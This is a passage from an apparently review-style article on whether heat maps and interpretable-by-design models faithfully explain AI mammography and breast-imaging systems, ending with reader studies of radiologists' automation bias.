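The results do not support so strong a claim. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so three of the four systems could barely tell these women apart, and a failing detector's heat maps reveal little about how a working one succeeds. Dice's coefficient also penalises wide maps heavily. A highlighted area of 93 square centimetres that completely contained a lesion of 2 square centimetres would score about 4%. The low figure for End2End could mean that its map covered half the breast, including the lesion, and the published examples do show high values over large areas. The study did not test faithfulness, so it cannot show whether End2End used all that tissue or Grad-CAM spread the credit too widely. The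 study acknowledges that saliency does not fully explain how a system decides.

### Maps of dense breasts

The woman with the faint asymmetry has dense breasts, where the radiologist most needs help and a heat map might be least reliable. Jaheen tested whether heat maps are less reliable in dense breasts, using a public American collection of mammograms. The main analysis used 1,345 images with a malignant lesion, from 751 patients. Of these images, 632 showed dense breasts (the two upper grades of an older BI-RADS scale) and 713 did not. He trained three types of network to tell malignant lesions from benign ones and explained each image using a network that had not been trained on that patient's mammograms.

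The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of non-dense breasts and 44% of dense ones. Integrated Gradients and occlusion also did worse in dense breasts. A randomly placed point would have landed that close slightly more often in dense breasts, so a difference in chance hit rates does not explain the gap.

The two groups had different cancers, however. In dense breasts 59% of the lesions were calcifications, compared with 32% in the others, and all the methods had more trouble with calcifications. Jaheen therefore estimated the effect of density while holding the mix of cases constant, using a regression of the form

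map score = *a* + *θ* · dense + (lesion type, lesion size, breast size, view and so on)

Here *θ* is the gap that remains between comparable lesions. He used two kinds of map score. One is the pointing game, and the other is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of average saliency per pixel inside the lesion to that in the rest of the breast. A gap of −1 on this logarithmic scale means that the ratio is half as large in dense breasts.

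| Method | Hits per 100 cancers, raw gap | Same, similar cases | Lesion-to-background ratio, raw gap | Same, similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Lesion type accounted for most of the difference in average score between dense and non-dense breasts. Calcifications scored 1.81 lower than masses on the ratio scale, and their share of lesions was 27 percentage points higher in dense breasts. That alone would lower the average for dense breasts by about 0.49.

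After the adjustment, only the occlusion gap (−0.56) was statistically significant in the main test, and most of it came from one of the three networks. When Jaheen let the mix of cases affect each method differently, which fitted the data better, all three gaps shrank to about −0.2 and none was significant. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that density itself makes maps worse for comparable lesions.

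But adjusting for lesion type may remove too much. Dense tissue hides masses more readily than calcifications, which may be part of why the cancers found in dense breasts are so often calcifications. If so, density worsens the maps partly through lesion type, and holding lesion type constant hides that part of the effect. With an adjustment only for breast size, view and a marker of where the image came from, Grad-CAM's gap on the ratio scale was −0.51, and its confidence interval excluded zero.

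The distinction matters less to the woman, who gets whatever map the software produces. Her finding isn't a calcification, so the closest available result is the one for masses. Among masses, Grad-CAM still missed 12 more cancers per 100 in dense breasts after adjustment, though this analysis was exploratory and had a wide margin of error (3 to 19).

The images are scans of X-ray film, so the figures may not apply to current digital machines. Every image also contained a lesion that a radiologist had already found, which excludes cancers that dense tissue hides completely. Jaheen sorted the lesions only into masses and calcifications, with no separate category for faint asymmetries. His networks had an average AUC of 0.79, below the results reported for commercial detectors, and the study is a single-author preprint. It is still the most careful test of saliency maps in mammography so far,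 mainly because Jaheen considered what else could have caused a gap.

### Checking the map against the model

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues published "sanity checks" based on the principle that a map explaining a trained network should change if someone scrambles what the network has learned. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, recount that some saliency methods proved insensitive to the network's weights or to the labels it had trained on. A map from such a method may outline a breast lesion well, but only because the lesion stands out in the image.

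Jaheen used the idea to find out where the density gap came from. When he replaced the learned weights with random ones, the gap vanished for Grad-CAM on all three networks and for Integrated Gradients on the one network he tested it on. He also made a map without a network, using a simple filter that marks small bright spots. That map scored 0.44 lower in dense breasts, so lesions there do stand out less, but the gap was larger for all three saliency methods. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from what the networks learned.

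A more direct test is to delete pixels from the image, starting with the most highlighted, and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall faster than when pixels are deleted in random order.

It is hard to choose what should replace the pixels removed to test a heat map. A mammogram with black squares in it is unlike the images the network was trained on, and the network's score may drop for that reason alone, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017. Hooker and colleagues addressed this by retraining the network on the altered images, and found that several saliency methods did little better than a random ranking of pixels. A later method, ROAD, fills each hole with values interpolated from neighbouring pixels, so the image still looks fairly natural.

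Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this choice matters, using breast MRI. They trained a *vision transformer*, a network that divides an image into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others, to classify breasts as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested seven saliency methods on 116 examinations, removing patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with an extremely low value ("black"), an extremely high one ("white") or the darkest value in the image. The fourth, attention masking, left the image unchanged but kept the network from using the patch in its calculation.

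The table gives the area under the confidence curve as the patches disappear. Lower is better, because it means that confidence collapsed sooner.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

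With attention masking, Grad-CAM outperformed random removal by 0.176. With black patches, the margin was 0.008, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. Black patches seem to sharply reduce the model's confidence wherever they fall, so the test no longer separates good maps from useless ones. A developer who used only black patches could wrongly conclude that no method works.

Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of the methods changes with how patches are removed. This is less convincing for the two best methods, because their confidence intervals overlap in every column. HiResCAM is a modified version of Grad-CAM that was meant to be more faithful, but in this study it was clearly less faithful than Grad-CAM under attention masking. In the malignant example they show, Grad-CAM's heat map is more diffuse than those of the other methods of its type, and a radiologist choosing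 a method by eye might well have rejected it.

The classifier was right only 57% of the time, though it was better at recognising malignant cases. The authors reasonably argue that a map should reflect what a model does whether or not the model is good. But they tested only one transformer on one MRI task, and the ranking may differ for mammography detectors built on other designs.

On mammograms, Jaheen used ROAD to replace between 1% and 20% of the breast. In 94% to 99% of the images, replacing the most highlighted pixels first lowered the model's score more than replacing the least highlighted first. This test is easy to pass. But since almost all the maps passed it, and Grad-CAM's hottest point missed about half of the cancers, many of the maps that missed must have contained at least some true information about the model.

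### Whether the model uses the lesion

If a map is at least partly faithful and still points away from the cancer, the model may be using other tissue. Jaheen tested this without a map. He filled in the lesion and a 5 mm border from the surrounding tissue and measured how far the score fell. He then did the same to as many as five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracted their average effect:

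reliance = (drop without the lesion) − (average drop without other tissue)

A result above zero means that the lesion affected the model's output more than ordinary tissue did. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, by 0.34 on the logit scale, or by 0.24 among similar cases. Some of the poor maps of dense breasts may therefore accurately show that the classifier relied less on the cancer.

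This would be a more serious problem for a hospital than a faulty heat map. A developer can replace the procedure that draws the map without changing the detector, but a detector that scores dense breasts partly on their background may be relying on a shortcut that only retraining would remove. It may also be using real signs of disease outside the outline. An earlier blurring experiment by Makino and colleagues, which didn't use heat maps, suggested that networks use fine detail outside the regions radiologists mark.

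### When a map should not point to a lesion

When a model estimates future risk, a heat map that misses the lesion may still be faithful to the model. Suppose a woman has a mammogram today and develops cancer in her left breast in five years. Today's image may show nothing to outline. If the model estimated a high risk because her breasts are dense, a faithful map would spread over the dense tissue on both sides. A map with a bright spot where the cancer later appeared would look more impressive, but it would misrepresent the basis for the model's estimate.

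In *Longitudinal Interpretability of Deep-Learning based Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model*, Klanecek and colleagues examined whether Mirai, the five-year risk model, relied more on the breast in which cancer eventually developed, and how this changed as the diagnosis came nearer. They took 1,210 examinations of women who developed cancer within six years and calculated the gradient for every pixel in all four images from each.

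In the fuller study that Pesapane and colleagues summarise, the heat maps shifted from highlighting areas near the lesion to highlighting general characteristics of the breast the longer before diagnosis the mammogram was taken. One to three years before diagnosis, the model seemed to pick up early signs that might not yet be detectable as a lesion. A pointing game would have scored the same method as good in one period and bad in another, even though the maps might have been equally faithful throughout.

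Comparing the two breasts is a sensible substitute for an outline, because the side the cancer was on can be checked later. The comparison alone cannot show that the maps are right, since a broken method might also produce a diffuse map. Gradients also have the weakness shown in the worked example: they assign no importance to a sign once the score has levelled off. Tests that remove pixels or scramble the weights need no lesion, so they still apply to risk models. Pesapane and colleagues recommend that developers state beforehand what an explanation should represent and then choose a test to match.

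This defence doesn't apply to a product that marks a particular spot for the radiologist to look at. She has to decide whether to recall the woman and, if so, what to examine, so a mark in the wrong place is an error for her even if it accurately shows which part of the image the model's output depended on.

### A correct location without a reason

Suppose the map over the faint asymmetry passes all these tests. Its hottest point lies on the patch, removing the patch lowers the score sharply, and scrambling the weights destroys the map. The radiologist then knows that this tissue contributed a good deal to the score of 85, so the score is less likely to have come from the lead letters or the other side of the breast.

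The radiologist still can't tell from the heat map which feature of the tissue the network responded to. Networks that responded to its brightness, its edge or its texture could all produce the same heat map. The difference would matter here because brightness alone would suggest overlapping normal tissue, while a ragged edge would worry her.

Selvaraju and colleagues noted this limit in their first paper on Grad-CAM. The method easily found the cat in a photograph, but they wrote that the coarse map left it unclear why the network had called the animal a tiger cat. They then combined Grad-CAM with a more detailed gradient method, which highlighted the stripes, ears and eyes. This worked because everyone knows what a tiger cat's stripes look like. On a faint asymmetry, the same method would highlight some pale streaks among others, and the radiologist would have to guess which property of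 those streaks the network had used.

Other reasons for a score have no location to highlight. If the model raised the score because a patch in the left breast has no match in the right, a map that marks the left patch does not show that comparison. The same is true if the model raised the score because of a change since the last mammogram. Grad-CAM also discards negative totals, so if the lack of a counterpart on the CC view had lowered the score, the map would not show it.

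A heat map might mislead a radiologist even when it highlights something she can name. Mirai uses benign calcifications to predict risk, according to *Using Explainable AI to Characterize Features in the Mirai Mammographic Breast Cancer*, so a faithful map would highlight them. If she took the highlighting to mean "suspicious", she would dismiss it as a false alarm, because the map cannot show her that the model may have used the calcifications as a sign of future risk rather than of existing cancer.

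## Models built to give reasons, and other kinds of explanation

Even a perfectly faithful heat map would not show the radiologist which property of the asymmetry had raised its score. Some researchers have responded by building *interpretable-by-design* models, which compute their output through intermediate steps intended to be understandable to people. Such a model might first classify a mass's margin as spiculated, then estimate the chance of cancer from that classification alone.

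### Rudin's case for readable models

The best-known advocate of such models is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In a 2019 article, she urged readers to stop explaining "black box" models in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable ones instead. She argued that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model in every case could replace it. She also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

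Rudin then helped to build one for mammograms, which Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) describe in *IAIA-BL*. They give two further reasons for wanting it, one of which is that a location doesn't explain a classification, as the tiger cat illustrated.

The other reason is that an opaque model may rely on the wrong information, such as the type of X-ray machine, or breast density as a clue to the woman's age. A radiologist who can read the model's steps can notice faulty reasoning before anyone acts on the prediction.

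### How IAIA-BL compares a mass with earlier ones

IAIA-BL analyses only masses that a radiologist has already found. The radiologist draws a box around a mass, and the program crops the image to that box and a little surrounding tissue. The model then classifies the margin as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated. Radiologists make the same judgement, because the margin is one of the main clues to whether a mass is cancer.

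The model's convolutional layers come from VGG-16, a general-purpose image network. They turn the cropped image into a 14 by 14 grid, with 512 numbers at each of the 196 positions. The model then compares every position with 11 *prototypes*: four for circumscribed margins, three for indistinct ones and four for spiculated ones. A prototype is also a list of 512 numbers. Training copies it from one position in one training image, so the program can display the part of the mammogram it came from.

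To compare a position with a prototype, the program squares the differences between the two lists and adds them up. It converts this distance *d* into a similarity:

similarity = log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + ε))

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With ε at 0.0001, an exact match has a similarity of 9.2, a distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, a distance of 1 gives 0.7 and a distance of 10 gives 0.1. For each prototype, the program averages the nine highest of the grid's 196 similarities, about 5%, because a margin runs around a mass and so covers more than one point. It can also overlay all 196 similarities on the image as a map.

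The program then multiplies the 11 averages by a set of weights and adds them up, which produces one score for each type of margin. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own type of margin and −1 between it and the other two types, and then adjusts these values. Finally, the program combines the circumscribed score *C*, the indistinct score *I* and the spiculated score *S*:

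*m* = −16*C* − 10*I* + 6*S*

P(cancer) = σ((*m* − 155) / 100)

where σ is the sigmoid function.

Suppose an invented mass has an average similarity of 2.5 to each spiculated prototype, 1 to each indistinct one and 0.5 to each circumscribed one. The totals are 10, 3 and 2. With the starting weights, the margin scores are:

*S* = 10 − 3 − 2 = 5

*I* = 3 − 10 − 2 = −9

*C* = 2 − 10 − 3 = −11

The malignancy score is then 176 + 90 + 30 = 296, and the estimated chance of cancer is σ(1.41), or 80%. The radiologist could look at the parts of the margin that the model matched to spicules from earlier patients, alongside those spicules.

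If the mass's similarities to the circumscribed and spiculated prototypes had been swapped, *m* would have been −56 and the chance of cancer 11%. A radiologist would still recommend a biopsy, because the usual cut-off is 2%. Barnett and colleagues point out that a radiologist would likewise recommend a biopsy for a mass with a 5% chance of cancer and for one with a 95% chance, and they think a probability alone is of little use to a radiologist for this reason.

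### What the weights hide

The last step of IAIA-BL has only three weights, but they are harder to interpret than they look. In the example, the mass's high score for a spiculated margin contributed only 30 of the 296 points, and its low scores for the other two types of margin contributed the rest.

Barnett and colleagues take the weight of −10 to mean that a high indistinct score points to a benign mass. But when a mass more closely resembles an indistinct prototype, the other two margin scores also fall. With the starting weights, one extra point of similarity changes *m* by −10 + 16 − 6, which is zero. Training adjusts the weights, so the real effect could be to raise or lower *m*. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), Moffett, Barnett and colleagues describe indistinct margins as moderately raising the model's estimate. The two papers share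 several authors, so the people who know the model best have described the same weight in opposite ways.

An intermediate step may also carry information that its name does not suggest, which researchers call *leakage*. IAIA-BL guards well against one form of it. The team trained the margin classifier without labels for which masses were malignant, then kept it fixed while fitting the final three weights. Training therefore could not adjust the "spiculated" score to predict cancer instead of spiculation.

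Another route remains open because the final step uses the raw margin scores. To report the type of margin, the program converts these scores into probabilities with softmax, a function whose output depends only on the differences between the scores. Suppose a second mass scores 5 points lower than the first on all three margins, with *C* = −16, *I* = −14 and *S* = 0. Its margin probabilities are identical to those of the first mass, but *m* rises to 396 and the chance of cancer rises from 80% to 92%.

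With the starting weights, this would happen if the second mass resembled every prototype more strongly, perhaps because of its contrast or density. A radiologist who saw only the margin probabilities would have no explanation for the extra 12 percentage points. How much this matters in the trained model is an open question.

### Keeping the prototypes on the lesion

The team first tried ProtoPNet, an existing prototype model that had worked well for identifying birds. It classified mammograms well, but some of its prototypes for "spiculated" masses showed healthy tissue. When it used those prototypes, its explanation for calling a mass spiculated was that part of the image looked like healthy tissue from another woman.

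To correct this, a radiologist marked the relevant parts of the margin on a small number of training images (Barnett and colleagues report 30, Moffett and colleagues 15). The new training program penalised a prototype for responding outside the marked area, or anywhere on a mass with a different type of margin. For images without these marks, it penalised responses outside the lesion.

The team measured *activation precision*, the share of the most strongly highlighted pixels that fall within the area a radiologist marked. On the test images, IAIA-BL scored 94% for the lesion as a whole, compared with 51% for ProtoPNet and 45% for a Grad-CAM map of an ordinary VGG-16. When the team counted only the part of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant, IAIA-BL's score fell to 41%, though this was still about twice as high as the alternatives.

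IAIA-BL classified margins as well as the opaque VGG-16, with AUCs of 0.951 and 0.947 respectively. Its AUC for predicting cancer was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.91 for the radiologists' estimates. The cancer test had only 75 cases, and the confidence interval for IAIA-BL ran from 0.74 to 0.94, so it could be as accurate as VGG-16 or considerably less accurate.

IAIA-BL also agreed more closely with the radiologist who labelled the margins than radiologists in earlier studies had agreed with one another. But the same radiologist labelled the training images, so the model may have learned one person's habits.

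### The same model at other hospitals

Moffett and colleagues tested IAIA-BL on 103 images from Emory University and 425 from the software company iCAD. They retrained the VGG-16 baseline because they found a bug in the 2021 version. AUCs for predicting cancer in the iCAD images would mean little, since all but two of the 449 masses were malignant.

| | Duke (original hospital) | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
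| Margin AUC, IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Margin AUC, ProtoPNet | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Margin AUC, VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Cancer AUC, IAIA-BL | 0.84 | 0.74 | – |
| Cancer AUC, ProtoPNet | 0.88 | 0.69 | – |
| Cancer AUC, VGG-16 | 0.88 | 0.80 | – |
| Highlighting on the lesion, IAIA-BL | 94% | 100% | 92% |
| Highlighting on the lesion, VGG-16 with Grad-CAM | 64% | 72% | 16% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Moffett and colleagues give IAIA-BL's cancer AUC at Emory as 0.84, but they also report a drop of 0.10 from Duke, which fits only the lower figure.)

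All three models were much worse at recognising margins at other sites than at Duke. For indistinct margins at Emory, IAIA-BL's AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The labels may explain part of the drop, since several radiologists labelled the margins at the other sites and radiologists often disagree about margins. The cancer figures are more reliable because biopsies established which masses were malignant.

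With a threshold chosen on the Duke images, IAIA-BL caught 26 of the 27 cancers at Emory but also flagged 65 of the 76 benign masses. VGG-16 also caught 26 cancers and flagged 43 benign masses.

Activation precision measures only location, so Moffett and colleagues are too generous in concluding that a model's interpretability can carry over to a new hospital even when its performance does not. At Emory, the highlighting stayed on the mass, but the model often misclassified the mass's margin. In those cases, a radiologist would have received an explanation that pointed to the right tissue but gave a false reason. The perfect location score is also partly due to Emory's boxes, which Moffett and colleagues found were looser around the lesion.

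The results also weaken a claim in *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), a shorter paper on IAIA-BL. It warns against using ProtoPNet and VGG-16 in practice because they use tissue outside the lesion. ProtoPNet's cancer AUC did fall the most. But VGG-16 had a higher AUC than IAIA-BL at Emory, though well within the margin of error. And the evidence that VGG-16 uses outside tissue comes from Grad-CAM, a method the IAIA-BL team itself considers unreliable.

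IAIA-BL's readable design did let the team largely rule out background tissue as the cause of its failure, because the prototypes responded to the lesion at every site. Nobody could have ruled it out as confidently for VGG-16.

### Whether similar means similar

A prototype explanation shows the radiologist two pictures, but the model compared two lists of 512 numbers. The layers that produce those numbers are as opaque as in any other network. The lists might be close because both patches contain spicules, or because the patches have the same grain or brightness, and the radiologist can't tell which from the pictures. The numbers at each position in the grid also depend on more of the image than the patch the program displays.

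A radiologist shown prototypes therefore no longer has to ask why the mass scored 80%, but she might well ask why the model counted this patch as similar to that one. A researcher could answer by editing the image, first smoothing away the spicules and then changing only the brightness, and checking which edit lowered the similarity. The researcher could also ask radiologists whether pairs that the model rates as similar look similar to them. Barnett and colleagues left studies with radiologists to future work.

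Some of IAIA-BL's explanations are encouraging. The model misclassified one spiculated mass as circumscribed, and its explanation highlighted only the smooth upper edge, missing the spicules below. A radiologist could quickly spot that mistake and overrule the model. For an indistinct mass, the model matched the blurred right side to an indistinct prototype and the sharper left side to circumscribed ones, which is roughly how a colleague might describe the mass.

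Fine detail is hard to capture with prototypes. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024) presents a successor that can learn prototypes at several scales, so one can cover a whole border and another a single thin spicule. Smaller prototypes reduce but don't remove doubt about what the model matched.

The doubt is greater when a prototype stands for a diagnosis. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes MUP-Net, a breast ultrasound model that uses nearly the same similarity formula. Its prototypes stand only for "benign" or "malignant". To keep them typical, the team used biopsy-confirmed lesions that radiologists had graded as clearly more or less suspicious, and left out the borderline grade 4b. MUP-Net reached an AUC of 0.902, but the radiologist learns from its explanation only that a lesion resembles an earlier case of cancer, and has to work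 out for herself what the two have in common.

### Patches and left-right differences

IAIA-BL needs someone to find the mass first, but GMIC, one of the New York University networks, works on the whole mammogram. According to *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images*, its design imitates a radiologist who glances over the image and then looks closely at a few places. A small network scans the mammogram and produces two coarse maps, one for benign lesions and one for malignant ones, with cells of 64 by 64 pixels. GMIC picks the six most promising squares, about 7% of the image in total, and a more powerful network processes them at full resolution. GMIC gives each square a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

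The maps determine which squares the second network receives, so they are part of the computation and not a later estimate of it. However, they do not fully explain the score, because the final step combines the weighted squares with a summary of the first network's features from the whole image, and that summary is not computed from the maps or the squares.

The maps also outlined lesions only moderately well, with an average Dice overlap of 0.325 for cancers. The version that localised cancers best had an AUC of 0.886, below GMIC's average, so a developer may have to choose between better maps and better detection.

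One of GMIC's successes closely resembles the case of the faint asymmetry. A 59-year-old woman with dense breasts had an asymmetry in her left breast. It looked unchanged from earlier mammograms, and the radiologist judged it benign, but GMIC's malignant map highlighted it. An ultrasound on the same day found an irregular mass 1.2 cm across, and a biopsy showed it was invasive cancer. This is a single example that the developers selected. GMIC's output would have shown the radiologist where to look, but not what was wrong with the tissue.

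In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether Mirai, the five-year risk model, relies on differences between the left and right breasts. They built a simpler model that uses only those differences. Its reason for a prediction is a comparison, which is hard to show with a heat map. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Donnelly described the model's predictions as "based solely on localized differences" between a woman's left and right breast tissue.

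Donnelly and colleagues found that AsymMirai approximated Mirai's predictive power, and concluded that differences between the left and right breasts were key to Mirai's predictions. The first finding is useful by itself because it suggests that a model with a single stated reason can come close to a very complex one in predicting risk.

The conclusion about Mirai is harder to defend, because two models can make similar predictions for different reasons. In the study of Mirai's internal features, 18 features that matched calcifications predicted five-year risk as well as the whole network did among women who had screened negative. That result would equally support a claim that Mirai's predictions depend mainly on calcifications. Both claims could be true, since a cluster of calcifications in one breast is also a difference between the breasts. A left-right difference therefore faithfully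 explains AsymMirai's output, but is only a plausible explanation of Mirai's.

It is also an incomplete reason for a radiologist. She would learn that the two breasts differ at a certain spot, but she would still have to find out whether the difference was a mass, a scar or a harmless variation in anatomy. Pesapane and colleagues note that Donnelly's team also looked at women in whom the model's reasoning stayed consistent from one year to the next.

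### Models that use BI-RADS descriptors

A more ambitious model would judge every feature of a lesion that radiologists describe, including its shape and margin, and then derive the diagnosis from those judgements. IAIA-BL does this with margins alone.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly achieve this with a system called IBUS, described in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*. They collected ultrasound images from 9,941 patients and had radiologists describe each lesion's shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and calcifications, and the appearance of the tissue behind it. IBUS outlines the lesion, estimates the chance of cancer and assigns a BI-RADS grade.

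One part of IBUS processes the image, another processes descriptors supplied by radiologists, and a later part combines the two. IBUS shows how much weight it gave each descriptor, but it doesn't generate the descriptors itself. The other systems in the comparison rely mainly on images, so some of IBUS's advantage over them may come from the radiologists' choice of descriptors.

Across 14 test datasets, IBUS had an AUC of 0.824. Zhong and colleagues retrained it leaving out one type of descriptor at a time, and the AUC fell most, to 0.781, without the margin descriptions. This is decent evidence that the network uses them.

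A radiologist cannot tell from a word's weight alone whether the word counted for or against cancer. "Indistinct" was among the two most heavily weighted words for both a cancer and a benign lesion. Removing a word shows the direction of its effect. Removing "indistinct" lowered the estimated chance of cancer for the malignant lesion by 74 percentage points. Removing "hypoechoic" (darker than the surrounding tissue) raised the estimate for the benign lesion by 33 points, and the network got the diagnosis wrong.

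The BI-RADS grades were less reliable. IBUS assigns a grade by looking up similar earlier cases, and its first choice matched the radiologists' grade 28.5% of the time on average. When Zhong and colleagues accepted a match anywhere in the top five, the figure rose to 83.4%, but that is a lenient test because there are only six grades. Most of the errors were between neighbouring grades. A disagreement between the grade and the estimated chance of cancer might still be a useful warning, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that a radiologist review such cases. They also tested IBUS with eight radiologists.

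### How well Rudin's case holds up

These models support Rudin's objection to post hoc explanation better than they support her claim about accuracy. IAIA-BL's similarities and GMIC's choice of squares help determine the score, whereas a Grad-CAM map plays no part in it. However, each model starts with layers that nobody can interpret, so none can be read from beginning to end.

Researchers also differ in how broadly they define "interpretable". Moffett and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which only one of 90 mammography models, IAIA-BL, was inherently interpretable. Pesapane and colleagues use a broader definition that includes GMIC, and they count six such models among their 14 studies.

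GMIC was more accurate than the ordinary network its developers compared it with, but it gives the least detailed reasons of the models discussed here. IAIA-BL gives more detailed reasons, and its AUC may be a few points lower as a result. Its developers expect that more data would improve it. They trained and tested it on only 453 images, after excluding 579 masses with obscured margins, more than half of their collection. They had good reason to exclude these masses, since an obscured margin is little help in judging whether a mass is cancer and usually means the woman needs more imaging, but a screening programme cannot leave those women out.

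A defender of opaque models could also object that a readable model can use only features that people have already named. A model limited to describing margins would have had nothing to describe in the 24 Norwegian cancers that specialists could not see even in hindsight. Rudin could answer that AsymMirai uses a difference that radiologists may not notice, but gives a reason they can understand. That is a fair answer, but so far it has been worked out only for predicting risk, not for detecting cancer.

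The radiologist with the faint asymmetry could not use IAIA-BL at all. An asymmetry is not a mass and has no margin to classify.

### Altered images, internal features and written reasons

A *counterfactual image* is a version of the mammogram that a program has altered just enough to change the model's output. The program might sharpen or soften the edge of the asymmetry without changing its brightness, and show that the score falls from 85 to 20. Unlike a heat map, this would show which property of the tissue mattered.

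Counterfactual images are a natural candidate for a faithful explanation, because the program runs the model on the altered image and records the result. The weak point is the program that makes the alterations. If it changes the edge and the texture together, the radiologist may attribute to the edge an effect that came from the texture. If it produces an image unlike any real mammogram, the score may fall for that reason alone, as happened with the black patches in the MRI experiment. Makino's blurred mammograms and Jaheen's filled-in lesions were simple versions of this method, and both taught researchers something about networks in general. There is much less evidence on how well altered images explain an individual woman's result. Pesapane and colleagues sort the main methods in their 14 studies into three families, none of which is counterfactual images.

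A sparse autoencoder, such as the one Nakka trained on Mammo-CLIP, lists the internal features that were active in an image and where they were active. Nakka found that about ten features were often enough for nearly the original accuracy. This is a more direct test of faithfulness than most, although the full network may combine those features with others. Naming the features is a separate problem, because a person has to look at example images and decide to call a feature "calcifications". For now the method is more useful to a developer looking for faults, such as the feature that responded to background, than to a radiologist with a patient.

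Written explanations come closest to what a colleague would offer. A *vision-language model*, which processes images and text together, could produce a description such as "focal asymmetry in the upper left breast with an ill-defined edge, new since the last examination". The radiologist could check each part of the description against the images, so it might help her even if it were unrelated to the score.

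The written explanation may not be faithful to how the score was produced. Such a model learns to write from radiologists' reports, in which suspicious lesions often have ill-defined edges, so it could mention an ill-defined edge because those words usually accompany a high score, without having used the edge at all. If a separate detector produced the score of 85, the sentence would be a post hoc explanation like a heat map, but more persuasive. A developer could test the explanation by altering the edge in the image and checking whether the sentence and the score change together. The three families in Pesapane and colleagues' review also leave out written explanations.

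## What explanations do to radiologists' decisions in experiments

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still leave a radiologist's decision unchanged, or change it for the worse. Researchers test how explanations affect decisions with reader studies, in which radiologists read a fixed set of images under different conditions. An explanation of the score of 85 might help the radiologist decide correctly about the asymmetry or notice that the software is wrong. It might also change how confident she is and how long she takes. An explanation can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a map could make her more confident in the software's advice, whether right or wrong, without making her more accurate.

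None of the 14 studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed was a reader study, so the evidence comes from a handful of other experiments. Most tested how the software's advice affects readers, and only a few added an explanation.

### Following a wrong suggestion

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to give a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

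| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, but when the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right. The inexperienced group was the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high.

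This is strong evidence of automation bias, though the size of the bias is uncertain. The abstract reports no readings without suggestions, so some of the gap could come from harder mammograms among the 12. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a wrong decision about the patient, since categories 4 and 5, for example, both lead to a biopsy.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found the same problem with computer-aided detection (CAD), the marking software used before deep learning. Radiologists who used CAD were more likely to miss a finding if CAD had missed it. In another study, CAD helped them find the easier cancers but made them worse at finding the difficult ones, apparently because they relied on it most when they were unsure.

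### When the software marks nothing

Most commercial detectors give a mark and a score instead of explicitly suggesting a category, but a radiologist may treat a missing mark as advice too. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied this with ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first interpreted 60 cases alone. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit's software, which displayed marks scoring 10 or more. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was often wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue in another 14.

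On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without the software to 39% (five or six) with it.

For the 14 healthy women with false marks, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% when they used the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such woman, whose images had three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read her mammogram without the software, but only two did so with it.

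Taib and colleagues interpret the missed cancers as automation bias. That is plausible, but both results also fit a simpler account, that the readers recalled fewer women the second time. All of them read without the software first, so a change in their habits between rounds would look like an effect of the software. A general reluctance to recall should also have lowered the readers' sensitivity for the 26 cancers that the software marked, so that figure would help to separate the two accounts, but the abstract does not give it.

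Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on the missed cancers, readers fixated on 0.44 points a second with the software and 0.47 without it. The average fixation also shortened in one set of cases, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The abstract and *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) report this change for the cases with false marks, whereas AuntMinnie reports it for the cases with missed cancers.

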